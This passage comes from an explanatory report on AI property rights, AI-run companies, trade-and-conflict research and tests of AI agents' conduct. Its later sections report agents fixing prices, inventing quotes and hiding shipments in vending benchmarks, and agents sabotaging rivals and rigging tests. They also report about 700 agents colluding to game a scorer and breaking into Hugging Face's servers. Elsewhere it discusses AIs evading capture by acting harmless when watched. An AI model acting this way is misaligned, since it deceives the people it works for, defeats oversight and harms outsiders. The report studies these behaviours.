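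Newer bills go further. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI systems personhood and declare them nonsentient, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would also stop them from marrying. Similar bills would bar AI systems from owning property or holding corporate office.

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". But in 2020 it asked for legislation to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

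These laws change little for now, because AI systems already have no legal rights or duties. AI Frontiers says the laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as legal persons on their own initiative. It also points out that the laws do not settle whether an AI may run a company, which is already a legal person. An AI barred from owning a warehouse might still control it by running the company that owns it.

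### Companies without people

It is hard to put a program in control of an ordinary corporation because Delaware and other states require directors to be human. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes a method that legal scholars have debated for more than a decade. Someone forms an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular program specifies, and then withdraws. The company still owns its bank account, and the program controls how the money is used.

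It is unclear how long such a company could last. Many states base their LLC laws on a model law that dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members. Fagan notes that the model law lists the dissolution rules an operating agreement may not change, and that this rule is not on the list. New York's version allows 180 days "or such other period" as the agreement provides. Even so, Fagan thinks existing law probably prohibits entities without people. A court might dissolve such a company as soon as somebody challenged it, so the company would give an AI's assets little protection.

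Keeping a human owner is much simpler. In May 2026 the financial company Meow announced that its customers' AI agents could form an LLC and open a bank account for it in a single conversation (Arvanaghi, 2026, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*). Meow presents the LLC as the customer's, so the agent runs a business that somebody else owns.

Delaware may create a legal form for this arrangement. A draft bill, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC, for a supervised 30-month trial. An AI agent would manage each AIC, and a single member would own it. The member could be a person or another Delaware company, but not another AIC, and an AIC without a member would have to close. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the legislature had not yet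 received the bill on 19 November.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that people will let AI run businesses regardless of the law, so it is better to give injured parties a defined party to sue for damages. John Nay heads Norm Ai, which leads the state's industry partnership on the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Delaware official who would chair the supervising committee. Most records that companies submit to that committee would be exempt from public disclosure.

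Much of the criticism concerns the owner's protection from liability. A member who has given the AIC enough capital would not normally be liable for its debts, except in cases such as fraud or deliberately breaking the law. Suppose an AIC with $5 million can earn another $2 million by taking a shortcut that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, but the company can lose only the $7 million it would then have, so its expected loss is $0.7 million. The shortcut is profitable for the company unless it starts with at least $18 million. The draft leaves the Secretary of State to set the minimum capital.

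Another clause may undo this protection. The member must keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the clause could make the member pay the whole $50 million. Andrew Baker, a law professor quoted in TechSpot, considers the protection too generous, while another law professor, Ann Lipton, questions whether it would work at all (Jenkins, 2026). In October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned of federal legislation to restrict such experiments.

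The draft gives the AI itself nothing to lose. Profits go to the member, who may retrain the agent or close the company at any time. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction, but the draft lets only the member sue to enforce the company's rights. The draft therefore differs sharply from Salib and Goldstein's proposal, in which an AI keeps the peace to protect what it owns. An agent that wanted its company to make money would still have some reason to avoid fines.

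### Agents that nobody can trace

Fagan asks who should own an AI that supports itself and makes new AIs without being told to. In Fagan's example, Parent, Inc. tells an AI to look for gaps between existing patents and make a profit. The AI secretly sets up another business, which sells medical software based on the AI's discoveries. Fagan argues that Parent should own the new business under the legal principle of accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. This rule encourages Parent to invest in the first AI, because Parent will receive whatever comes of it. The economist Tyler Cowen, by contrast, had suggested that nobody would own AIs that arise in this way.

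Accession does not work if nobody can tell where an AI came from. Its creator may have lost track of it, or hidden the connection to avoid tax and liability. An untaxed AI that prepared people's tax returns could undercut every competitor that paid tax, so Fagan wants each AI to have an owner who can be taxed. If the AI sits on a firm's private server, Fagan would give it to the firm. If it runs on a public cloud service, it would go to whoever first gains decrypted access, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Anti-hacking laws would have to change to allow this.

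Some AIs would cost more to capture than they were worth, and others might be doing harm. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties for capturing these AIs. He opposes automatic government ownership, because officials without competitors would have little reason to hurry.

A bounty could tempt people to release untraceable AIs and then "catch" them, unless investigators could tell who had made them. A larger problem is that the scheme works only if humans, or AIs working for them, can overpower the AI they are hunting. Fagan accepts that an AI might become skilled at hiding, by changing its code or behaving harmlessly whenever somebody might be watching. A rule that lets anyone capture it would also give a misaligned AI a strong reason to hide. Fagan considers letting such an AI own itself and pay its own taxes, but objects that it could hide income by creating untraceable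 AIs of its own.

### Registering AI agents

Hadfield wants governments to register AI agents, as they do companies, so that anyone with a claim can find out who is responsible. If a legislature made users liable for their agents, the register would link each agent to a person or business. If it instead allowed agents to own property and be sued, the register would record their assets, and the agents would need enough money or insurance to pay claims.

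Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, much as employers must check that a new employee is allowed to work. That would give developers a reason to register their agents, since unregistered agents would struggle to find customers. A government could also punish an agent by revoking its registration, which Hadfield describes as a form of "off-switch".

Revoking an agent's registration would stop it from trading with businesses that check the register, but would not shut it down. Suppose an agent earns $100 a day, $90 of it from such businesses. It would lose that $90 if its registration were revoked. If most of its customers were later AI agents that ignored the register, and only $20 came from businesses that checked, it could break the law and still earn $80 a day. Registration therefore deters agents best while they depend on law-abiding customers,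 as Arthur Andersen did.

### Obedience by incentive and by design

Arbel and colleagues want the law to give AI agents reasons of their own to obey. They propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could act only by using a secure digital certificate, so each contract or payment could be traced to the company and its owners. The AIs would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals. Any others might spend the money on something else. If an A-corp caused harm, a fine would then fall on a group of AIs with shared goals, which would have reason to avoid further fines.

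This could work even on misaligned agents, but it has the usual weaknesses of deterrence. Human ownership adds another, because the more easily the owners can empty the company's account, the less the AIs have to protect by behaving well.

The alternative is to train agents to obey the law whether or not anybody can punish them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, such as government, should refuse illegal orders from the people they work for. Earlier writers imagined programmers translating statutes into code, but AI systems can now read and reason about laws as written. O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents, which would not require giving them the full rights of a person.

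An agent designed to obey the law would show restraint in the sense used earlier. It would also refuse to help the head of a company seize other people's assets. Fines on AIs do little to prevent such seizures when the AIs are following orders. But developers have to get the training right, and they cannot confirm that they have from the agent's good conduct under supervision.

The two approaches can support each other while courts are strong enough to punish agents. If training succeeded with 95 agents out of 100, fines might still deter the other five. Once agents became too powerful to punish, only the training would be left.

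Even an AI agent that obeyed the law perfectly would protect owners only as well as the law does. Laws are often unclear or differ between countries, and people routinely ignore some of them, such as the highway speed limit in the Econlib example. Laws can also authorise taking property. In 1765 a law-following agent working for the East India Company could have collected Bengal's taxes legally, because the emperor had granted the company the right to do so.

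## Studies of trade, theft and conflict among people

People have reasons besides fear of the law to leave a neighbour's property alone. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that nations that trade come to depend on each other and so tend towards peace, and Salib and Goldstein cite modern research on this idea to support AI rights. Most of that research compares countries, which no court can reliably punish. Other researchers have studied towns, voters and players in laboratory games.

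### Trade and disputes between countries

Political scientists who study trade and conflict usually compare pairs of countries year by year. They record how much each pair traded and whether the two had a militarised dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to a full war. Oneal and Russett (1999), in *The Kantian Peace*, did this for 1885 to 1992 and found that trade, democracy and shared membership of international organisations were all associated with fewer disputes.

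Two years later, Oneal and Russett (2001) reported in *Causes of Peace* that when two countries both depend economically on their trade with each other, their yearly risk of a dispute is 43 per cent lower than a typical pair's. That would lower the baseline risk of 3.1 per cent in their earlier article to about 1.8 per cent.

These studies score each pair of countries by the one that depends less on their trade. If two countries with economies of 20 and 2,000 trade goods worth 2 a year, the trade is 10 per cent of the smaller economy but only 0.1 per cent of the larger, so the pair counts as barely dependent. Humans who relied on AI agents for nearly everything, but sold them very little, would be in the smaller country's position.

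Oneal and Russett's data cover only disputes between recognised states and leave out colonial wars. Conquests like those of the Cherokee and the Tasmanians would therefore not count even if they had happened after 1885. Oneal and Russett also write that overwhelming power makes conflict less likely, but the weaker side is not necessarily safe. As in Fearon's model, it may give up what the stronger side wants. If it does so before anyone makes an open threat, the data record no dispute.

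Peace may also cause trade, because merchants avoid places where they expect fighting. Oneal and Russett therefore tested whether past trade helps predict disputes between two countries after allowing for their past disputes. They found that it does, and that the effect of trade on disputes is stronger than the reverse, since a dispute reduces trade by only about 8 per cent. This is evidence on which came first, but it cannot rule out that merchants foresaw disputes and left before they began.

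### Why the studies disagree

Barbieri (1996) found in *Economic Interdependence* that pairs of countries with extensive economic ties were more likely to have disputes, although the ties seemed to make little difference to whether they went to war. She examined 14,341 yearly observations of country pairs from 1870 to 1938, which included 270 disputes and 14 wars.

Oneal and Russett think their results differ from Barbieri's mainly because she did not measure trade against the size of each economy. A country that trades very little, but does nearly all of it with one neighbour, looks dependent on that neighbour when measured by share of trade, but not when measured by trade relative to the size of its economy. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, point out that Barbieri also did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries do and have more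 to fight over, such as borders and minorities, so trade can appear to cause conflict when proximity explains both.

Researchers also dispute the statistics. When Nathaniel Beck and colleagues controlled for the years since two countries last had a dispute, democracy still seemed to promote peace but trade no longer did. Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, replied with data for 1950 to 1992 and again found that trade reduces conflict. They argued that long periods of peace may result from trade, so controlling for them hides part of trade's effect.

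Disputes between countries are often connected, as when Britain and France both declared war on Germany over Poland in 1939, but most studies count each pair of countries as separate evidence. When *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies* accounted for these connections and for geography, trade lost most of its statistical power to predict disputes.

Theory also leaves it unclear whether trade promotes peace. Schneider and Barbieri (1999), in *Globalization and Peace*, reviewed the research and found arguments that economic ties could help peace or harm it. Trade makes war more expensive, but it also gives the less dependent side a way to coerce the other. Schneider, Barbieri and Gleditsch (2003), in *Does Globalization Contribute to Peace?*, introduced a collection of studies in which trade reduced conflict between some countries but not others, depending partly on whether they were democratic.

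### Having other people to trade with

Martin and colleagues separated a country's trade with a possible enemy from its trade with everyone else. Their model builds on Fearon's point that private information can make bargaining fail. For two countries in a dispute, the model gives:

chance of armed conflict = 1 − *G*² ÷ (4 × *V*² × *W*₁ × *W*₂)

Here *G* is the total the two countries would lose by fighting, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are what each could expect to have in a war, and *V* measures how much each side knows that the other does not. Suppose that *W*₁ and *W*₂ are both 1 and *V* is 0.2. Then 44 per cent of disputes lead to armed conflict if *G* is 0.3, and 75 per cent do if *G* is 0.2.

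Trade between the two countries increases *G*, because war would interrupt that trade. Trade with other countries reduces *G*, because each side can then more easily replace the other as a trading partner.

Martin and colleagues tested this on military conflicts from 1950 to 2000. They estimated the yearly risk of conflict in 2000 for countries less than 1,000 km apart, and what that risk would have been if trade had stayed at its 1970 level.

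| Level of trade | Yearly risk of conflict |
|---|---|
| Actual trade in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else as in 1970 | 3.41% |
| All trade as in 1970 | 3.67% |

By this estimate, these countries' growing trade with each other reduced the risk of conflict between them, but their growing trade with other countries raised it by more, so the overall risk rose by about a fifth. The risk hardly changed for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

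An AI agent that did most of its business with other AIs would resemble a country with many alternative partners.

The same paper has some evidence on whether third parties punish countries that fight. A conflict reduced trade between the two opponents by 22 to 38 per cent in the year it happened, depending on the method, and that trade took about 17 years to recover fully. But their exports to other countries did not clearly change, and their imports from other countries fell by at most about 5 per cent. This is some evidence against the precedent argument, which depends on other owners turning against an aggressor. The test is indirect, however, because the figures combine attackers with the countries they attacked.

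The economists Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun, by contrast, found that openness to world trade also promotes peace, especially between distant countries. Their finding, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), is based on 243,225 observations over the same half-century. In a Cato Institute brief, they suggest that countries prefer to trade with peaceful partners, so a conflict with one country can damage trade with others. The small changes that Martin and colleagues measured give this explanation little support.

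In *Trade and War, Revisited*, Ito (2025) used data for 1976 to 2014 to repeat the analysis by Martin and colleagues. Like them, Ito used trade from four years earlier, but could not distinguish either of their effects from zero. Ito also corrected what looked like errors in a variable they had used to separate cause from effect, and the corrected variable no longer predicted trade as it should.

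Ito found that doubling trade lowers the yearly risk of a dispute between two democracies by about 0.05 percentage points, roughly a tenth of the average risk in the data (0.44 per cent). Trade had no clear effect between two authoritarian states. Ito attributes the difference to democratic governments having to listen to voters and companies that would lose from a war. If so, trade restrains a country partly through people inside it who can object, and an AI agent might have no one inside it to do so.

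### Cheaper air freight as a test

The best recent evidence comes from *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which looked for changes in trade that had nothing to do with politics. From the 1960s, better aircraft made it cheaper to send goods by air, which helped some pairs of countries much more than others because of geography. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the researchers co-wrote, gives the example of Lithuania and Iraq, which are 14,000 km apart by sea but less than 3,000 km by air. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so aircraft changed little for them.

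Feng and colleagues compared how trade and conflict between pairs of countries changed from 1962 to 2014. When air freight caused trade between two countries to double, their risk of military conflict fell by about 30 per cent, and their governments became less likely to see each other as rivals. They found a similar pattern after 1985, when the Soviet Union opened its airspace, which shortened flights between western Europe and East Asia.

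This design deals with reverse causation much better than the earlier ones, since a future war could not have changed the length of a sea route. But aircraft also carry tourists, students and diplomats, so some of the benefit may come from people getting to know each other rather than from trade. The 30 per cent figure is also an average across countries that mostly needed what they bought.

### Why trade did not prevent war in 1914

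Shortly before the First World War, the writer Norman Angell argued that economic ties had made war between great powers too costly. Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1913, and they went to war a year later. Oneal and Russett found that the average level of trade among countries does not predict disputes in data that end in 1939, mainly because trade was higher in 1914 than between the wars.

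One war cannot refute a claim about averages, since a 43 per cent reduction in the risk of war still leaves more than half of it. But the outbreak of the First World War in 1914 is evidence against a prediction that Martin and colleagues draw from their model, that worldwide trade makes local wars more likely and global wars less likely.

Angell was right that the war would be ruinous. But some German leaders expected Russia to finish rearming by about 1917 and preferred to fight before then. This made Germany the declining side in Powell's model. Trade could have stopped Germany only if its leaders had thought losing that trade would be worse than facing a stronger Russia.

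Dependence on trade can be a reason to attack. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until the American government cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. That December, Japan attacked the United States and set out to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence makes peace more likely only while the dependent country expects trade to continue. An AI agent that relied on human-owned power stations might likewise seize them if it thought their owners were about to cut off its electricity.

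### Hindus and Muslims in Indian ports

The economist Saumitra Jha studied trade between neighbours in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013). In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had an advantage in Indian Ocean trade, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca supported a huge market open only to Muslims. Hindus in Indian ports could supply goods and credit but could not enter that market themselves.

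Jha found that these former ports had about one-fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots as comparable towns between 1850 and 1950, even though their populations were more mixed. From 1950 to 1995, they had about half as many. To check that peaceful towns had not attracted trade, he used the location of medieval natural harbours, many of which have since silted up. This makes reverse causation less likely, although tolerant families may still have chosen to settle in the ports.

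In Jha's account, trade encouraged tolerance only when each group offered something the other lacked, neither could easily copy or steal what the other offered, and both shared in the gains. A mob could burn a Muslim merchant's warehouse but could not take over his connections in Mecca. Land, power stations and computers can be seized, so their human owners lack this protection. Human skills are harder to seize, but AI developers are trying to copy them.

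### Israeli voters with shares

Jha and Moses Shayo ran a randomised trial before Israel's 2015 election, which they reported in *Valuing Peace* (2019). They recruited more than a thousand likely voters, gave some of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 or $100, and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks. Participants received no political messages, but those with assets became about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process.

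Jha and Shayo assigned the assets at random, so they could be confident that the assets caused the change. The sums were too small to give anyone a financial reason to change their vote. Instead, participants became more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to making concessions for peace.

Unusually, the trial studied members of the stronger side in a very unequal conflict. But it measured votes and attitudes rather than violence, and the participants changed their minds because they learned from trading. An AI agent that already followed the markets closely might have little to learn about the economic cost of a war. If it concluded that a war with humans would hardly affect its investments, that knowledge would not restrain it.

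### Theft in the laboratory

Erik Kimbrough, Vernon Smith and Bart Wilson ran a laboratory experiment with no equivalent of police, reported in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (2010). Participants produced two goods on a computer screen and earned real money from them. They could earn more by specialising and swapping, but they could also take goods from one another, and nothing in the software prevented or punished theft.

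Theft continued in some groups and kept them poor, while others used the chat system to agree to stop stealing and then prospered through trade. In an earlier experiment by the same economists, from 2008, groups that had started without enforced property rights were later worse at specialising and at trading over long distances. If AI agents behave similarly, the rules under which they first trade could have lasting effects.

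These participants were roughly equal, could not injure each other and risked only modest sums. Stealing also hurt the thief, because a neighbour who was robbed of everything had no reason to produce more. An agent that could produce both goods alone would have had much less reason to join the agreement.

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested Hirshleifer's paradox of power, the idea that the poorer side in a conflict can catch up with the richer. Two players started with unequal resources, and each divided theirs between producing for a common pot and fighting over how to split it.

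Suppose one player has 150 units of resources and the other has 50, and whatever they don't spend on fighting goes into a pot that they divide. If each player's share of the pot equals its share of the fighting effort, both spend 50 on fighting and each ends up with 50. If fighting strength rises with the fourth power of effort, the poorer player still spends everything on fighting and the richer one spends about 69. The poorer player then ends up with about 17 and the richer one with about 63.

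| How fighting effort counts | Richer player's income | Poorer player's income |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to effort | 50 | 50 |
| Fourth power of effort | About 63 | About 17 |

The experiments broadly confirmed both predictions. Poorer players caught up when extra fighting effort brought only a modest advantage, and richer players pulled ahead when it was decisive. Even the first result is not very reassuring for humans, because the poorer player catches up by putting everything into fighting. The experiments also did not test a gap in which one player had a thousand times as much as the other.

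In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List tested whether people respect a stranger's money when they neither need the stranger nor fear punishment. In one version, a player could take up to $5 from an anonymous stranger who had no way to respond. When List had handed out the money, many players took as much as they could. When both players had earned their money by working, about two-thirds neither took nor gave anything, though the amounts were small.

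### If one side stops needing the other

The findings about countries depend most directly on mutual need, because trade discourages war only if losing it would hurt. If the estimate by Feng and colleagues also holds when trade falls, each halving of trade raises the risk of conflict by about 43 per cent, and a fall to an eighth of its former level would nearly triple the risk. These figures are only a rough guide, because the data include no country that could do without all the others.

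Peace in the Indian ports outlasted the need that produced it. Europeans broke the Muslim merchants' hold on overseas trade about two centuries before the first period for which Jha counted riots, yet the former ports were still much calmer than other towns. The difference shrank after 1950. Jha attributes what remained to local organisations and occupations that families passed on. Early trade between humans and AIs might leave similar habits, but developers can replace or retrain an AI within months, and the new version might not keep those habits.

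List's players held back because they felt that people should keep what they have earned, and need influenced them least. Humans learn this feeling from one another and perhaps partly inherit it. An AI agent trained on human writing might act on the same principle, but only tests on AI agents can show whether it does.

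## How AI agents have treated property in trials and in use

Most of List's players left a stranger's earned money alone, although nobody could punish them for taking it. Since 2024, AI agents have had many similar opportunities to take what isn't theirs, first in simulated towns and shops and more recently on other people's computers.

### Towns where agents can steal

An early experiment, *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), tested Thomas Hobbes's idea that people without a government fight until they accept a ruler. Each simulated day, an agent could farm, rob another agent or offer it a trade. The agents fought at first, then submitted to a common ruler and settled into peaceful exchange. The result may reveal little about how agents behave, since their language models' training data probably included Hobbes's work.

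Emergence AI later built a larger town, Emergence World, and ran it five times for 15 simulated days with ten agents. Four runs used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The town had a constitution and a police station, but nobody enforced the rules. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents turned violent and all died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also died, but with little violence. The Gemini 3 Flash agents were violent, but all of them survived. One run per model is too few to rule out chance. From the logs, it also appears that the agents died because they ran out of energy and that they gained nothing of value from crime.

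Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, rebuilt the town to test the effects of enforcement. They used a newer Grok model and ran the town 79 times across four studies. Agents could earn credits by working, but they could also steal, punch, intimidate and burn buildings. In the second study, a theft could yield up to 40 credits, each worth one recharge of energy.

That study compared four sets of rules, with five runs of each. Two of the sets included penalties, and under those agents could report crimes. Under one, a report led to a penalty only as often as police in New South Wales take action over similar crimes. Under the other, a tamper-proof record proved every valid report. Most of the crimes came from an agent named Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict".

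| Rules | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 |
| Penalties, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 |
| Penalties, certain proof | 251 | 9 |
| Software blocks every crime | 0 | 0 |

Penalties did not restrain Anchor, an agent that was supposed to create conflict and treated being reported as more of it. The other nine agents committed about half as many crimes when penalties were uncertain and a quarter as many when proof was certain. Offenders committed 61 crimes in revenge against agents that had reported them.

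Deterrence would produce that pattern, but the evidence is weak. In the runs where a reported crime was always proven, victims reported only 4 per cent of crimes, so the agents had little experience of being caught. The agents had been told in their instructions that proof was certain, and this may have mattered more than the penalties. Almost all the crime in the first study was intimidation, so the trials are also better evidence about aggression than about theft.

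The fourth study concerns agents that control the rules. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and let one organisation run the town's records. When that organisation cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, but upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The victims kept filing reports, and none proposed expelling the cheats, although the rules allowed it. When each organisation checked the records for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing in ten runs. The researchers helped design the record system, so they had an interest in this result, but they published their plans in advance and their data afterwards.

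In other trials, too, rules that made cheating impossible worked better than rules that punished it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than fines or a court. They also cite CoopEval, a comparison of four ways to encourage cooperation, in which contracts and mediation worked far better than repeated dealings or reputation. This supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on enforceable contracts over reputation. But these agents could not defy the software that enforced their contracts, whereas a powerful AI might defy a court.

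An AI agent's promises may have no effect unless something enforces them. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) notes that agents may describe loans that never change anyone's balance, or promise access to things they do not control. It concludes that economic relations among agents depend on the rights and consequences that their environment enforces.

### Shops, suppliers and customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, at a loss. Andon Labs, the safety company that helped run the shop, also tests agents in simulation. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible. In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location.

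The agents usually paid for what they bought, but many lied or fixed prices. The table lists the main misconduct by models released in 2026, in order of release.

| Model | Price-fixing | Dealings with suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formed a cartel | Invented rival quotes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Cartels in 4 of 12 runs | No deception found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cartels in 9 of 12 runs | Invented a rival quote |
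| Claude Opus 5 | Joined schemes and broke 11 truces | Invented rival quotes and rarely paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Invented price histories |
| GPT-6 Sol | None | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | None | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |

Conduct did not improve steadily as the models became more capable. In February, Futurism reported a cartel involving Opus 4.6. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) later found fewer cartels and no deception, but two weeks after that Fable 5 reversed much of the improvement. The figures of 4 and 9 runs in 12 come from the company's other, internal business simulations.

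Keeping goods without paying for them is expropriation, unlike forming a cartel, which leaves customers free to refuse to buy. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods without paying, and that Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of staying silent about deliveries that a supplier had sent twice. These results come from six solo runs per model and four Arena games.

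Some agents broke rules they had acknowledged. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to persuade it. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoided misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does the most harm, which would mean it behaved well as though deterred by the risk of getting caught.

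Fable 5 also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that reasons this way might treat real customers better, so it may cheat more often in simulated shops than it would in real ones.

Cheating did not consistently raise earnings. Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessors and earned less. But GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who received a faulty item and still made more money than Opus 4.7, which refunded nobody, when the two competed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded only $8.54 in total over six Arena runs. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

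Agents can also be careless with property entrusted to them. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes an AI shopkeeper in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

At the end of November 2026, Andon Labs let Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon agents each start and run five real businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. Astra did best, losing an average of $89 per business without selling anything. A business printing same-day funeral programmes, listed on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, made two sales and lost $503.

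The money was real, but it was not the agents' own, so a failed business cost them only a place on a leaderboard.

### Markets and rival agents

Agents that sell in the same market have often found ways to raise prices together. In a 2023 experiment, firms run by GPT-4 came close to cartel prices once they could talk to one another, according to the survey *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026). *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* measured how often slightly later models fixed prices in auctions. Although nobody had suggested it to the agents, serious price-fixing occurred in 75 per cent of games with Grok 4, 51 per cent with OpenAI's o3 and 36 per cent with Claude Opus 4.

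Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even after Anthropic removed every direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. In one study reviewed in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), only strict enforcement curbed such collusion, although most of this research uses very small markets, often with two agents.

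Collusion matters for human owners because the precedent argument depends on AIs being wary of one another. The pricing agents had competing interests but quickly colluded at the customers' expense. However, Opus 5's broken truces show that such arrangements can be unstable.

An agent can also do badly for its owner without anyone cheating. In December 2025 Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for 69 of its staff without asking them to approve the deals. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). They haggled over a snowboard, a bag of 19 ping-pong balls and a day with someone's dog, and the staff handed over what their agents had promised.

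Anthropic also ran three practice versions of the market. In two of the four versions, including the real one in the count, it gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus was the seller and cost $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One buyer got the same broken bicycle from the same seller for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. Participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had tried both preferred what Haiku had got them. An owner whose property rights are respected can still lose wealth through a long series of slightly bad bargains, and may not notice.

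Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which agents shop on behalf of customers and other agents sell on behalf of businesses. It tested, among other things, how easily agents could be fooled, and found that businesses' agents could manipulate customers' agents.

In the experiment closest to a property dispute, Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Only one version could remain in use, so each agent's success undid the others' work.

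Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model it tested, and every model started sabotaging its rivals. Agents stopped one another's programs, locked one another out and disguised their own work as somebody else's. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

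In several of these episodes the agents settled ownership without a court by agreeing to a contest over whose version was best, and the losers gave up their claims. But in one case the eventual winner had chosen performance tests that would favour its own language, and had taken care that the others would not notice. The agents were also equals, and a truce among three copies of the same model is weak evidence that a strong agent would offer one to a weak owner.

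### Break-ins at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, agents targeted property belonging to outsiders. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software and intended to keep each one isolated. Some agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) what happened when these agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another.

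About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to get a passing score by cheating. They were worried because they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work, but OpenAI had never switched this check on. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined an attack on its systems and gained control of some of its servers. METR found that the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked than in stealing answers.

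The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they wanted to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon took part. At least one refused. A comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong copy of the report, quotes the refusing agent's conclusion that another agent's uploads were malicious.

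The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent went further than refusing and tried to report or stop the others. The incident suggests that agents will not police one another by default. It does not refute Assadi's suggestion that AIs might do so, because that suggestion concerns AIs that own property.

The agents were much more considerate towards one another. METR found that they developed signals such as "owner", "HOLD" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another's work on shared tools, though these sometimes failed. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. So the agents respected claims within the group while breaking into an outside company's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares predict this combination, but Assadi thinks AIs would avoid it for fear of the precedent it would set.

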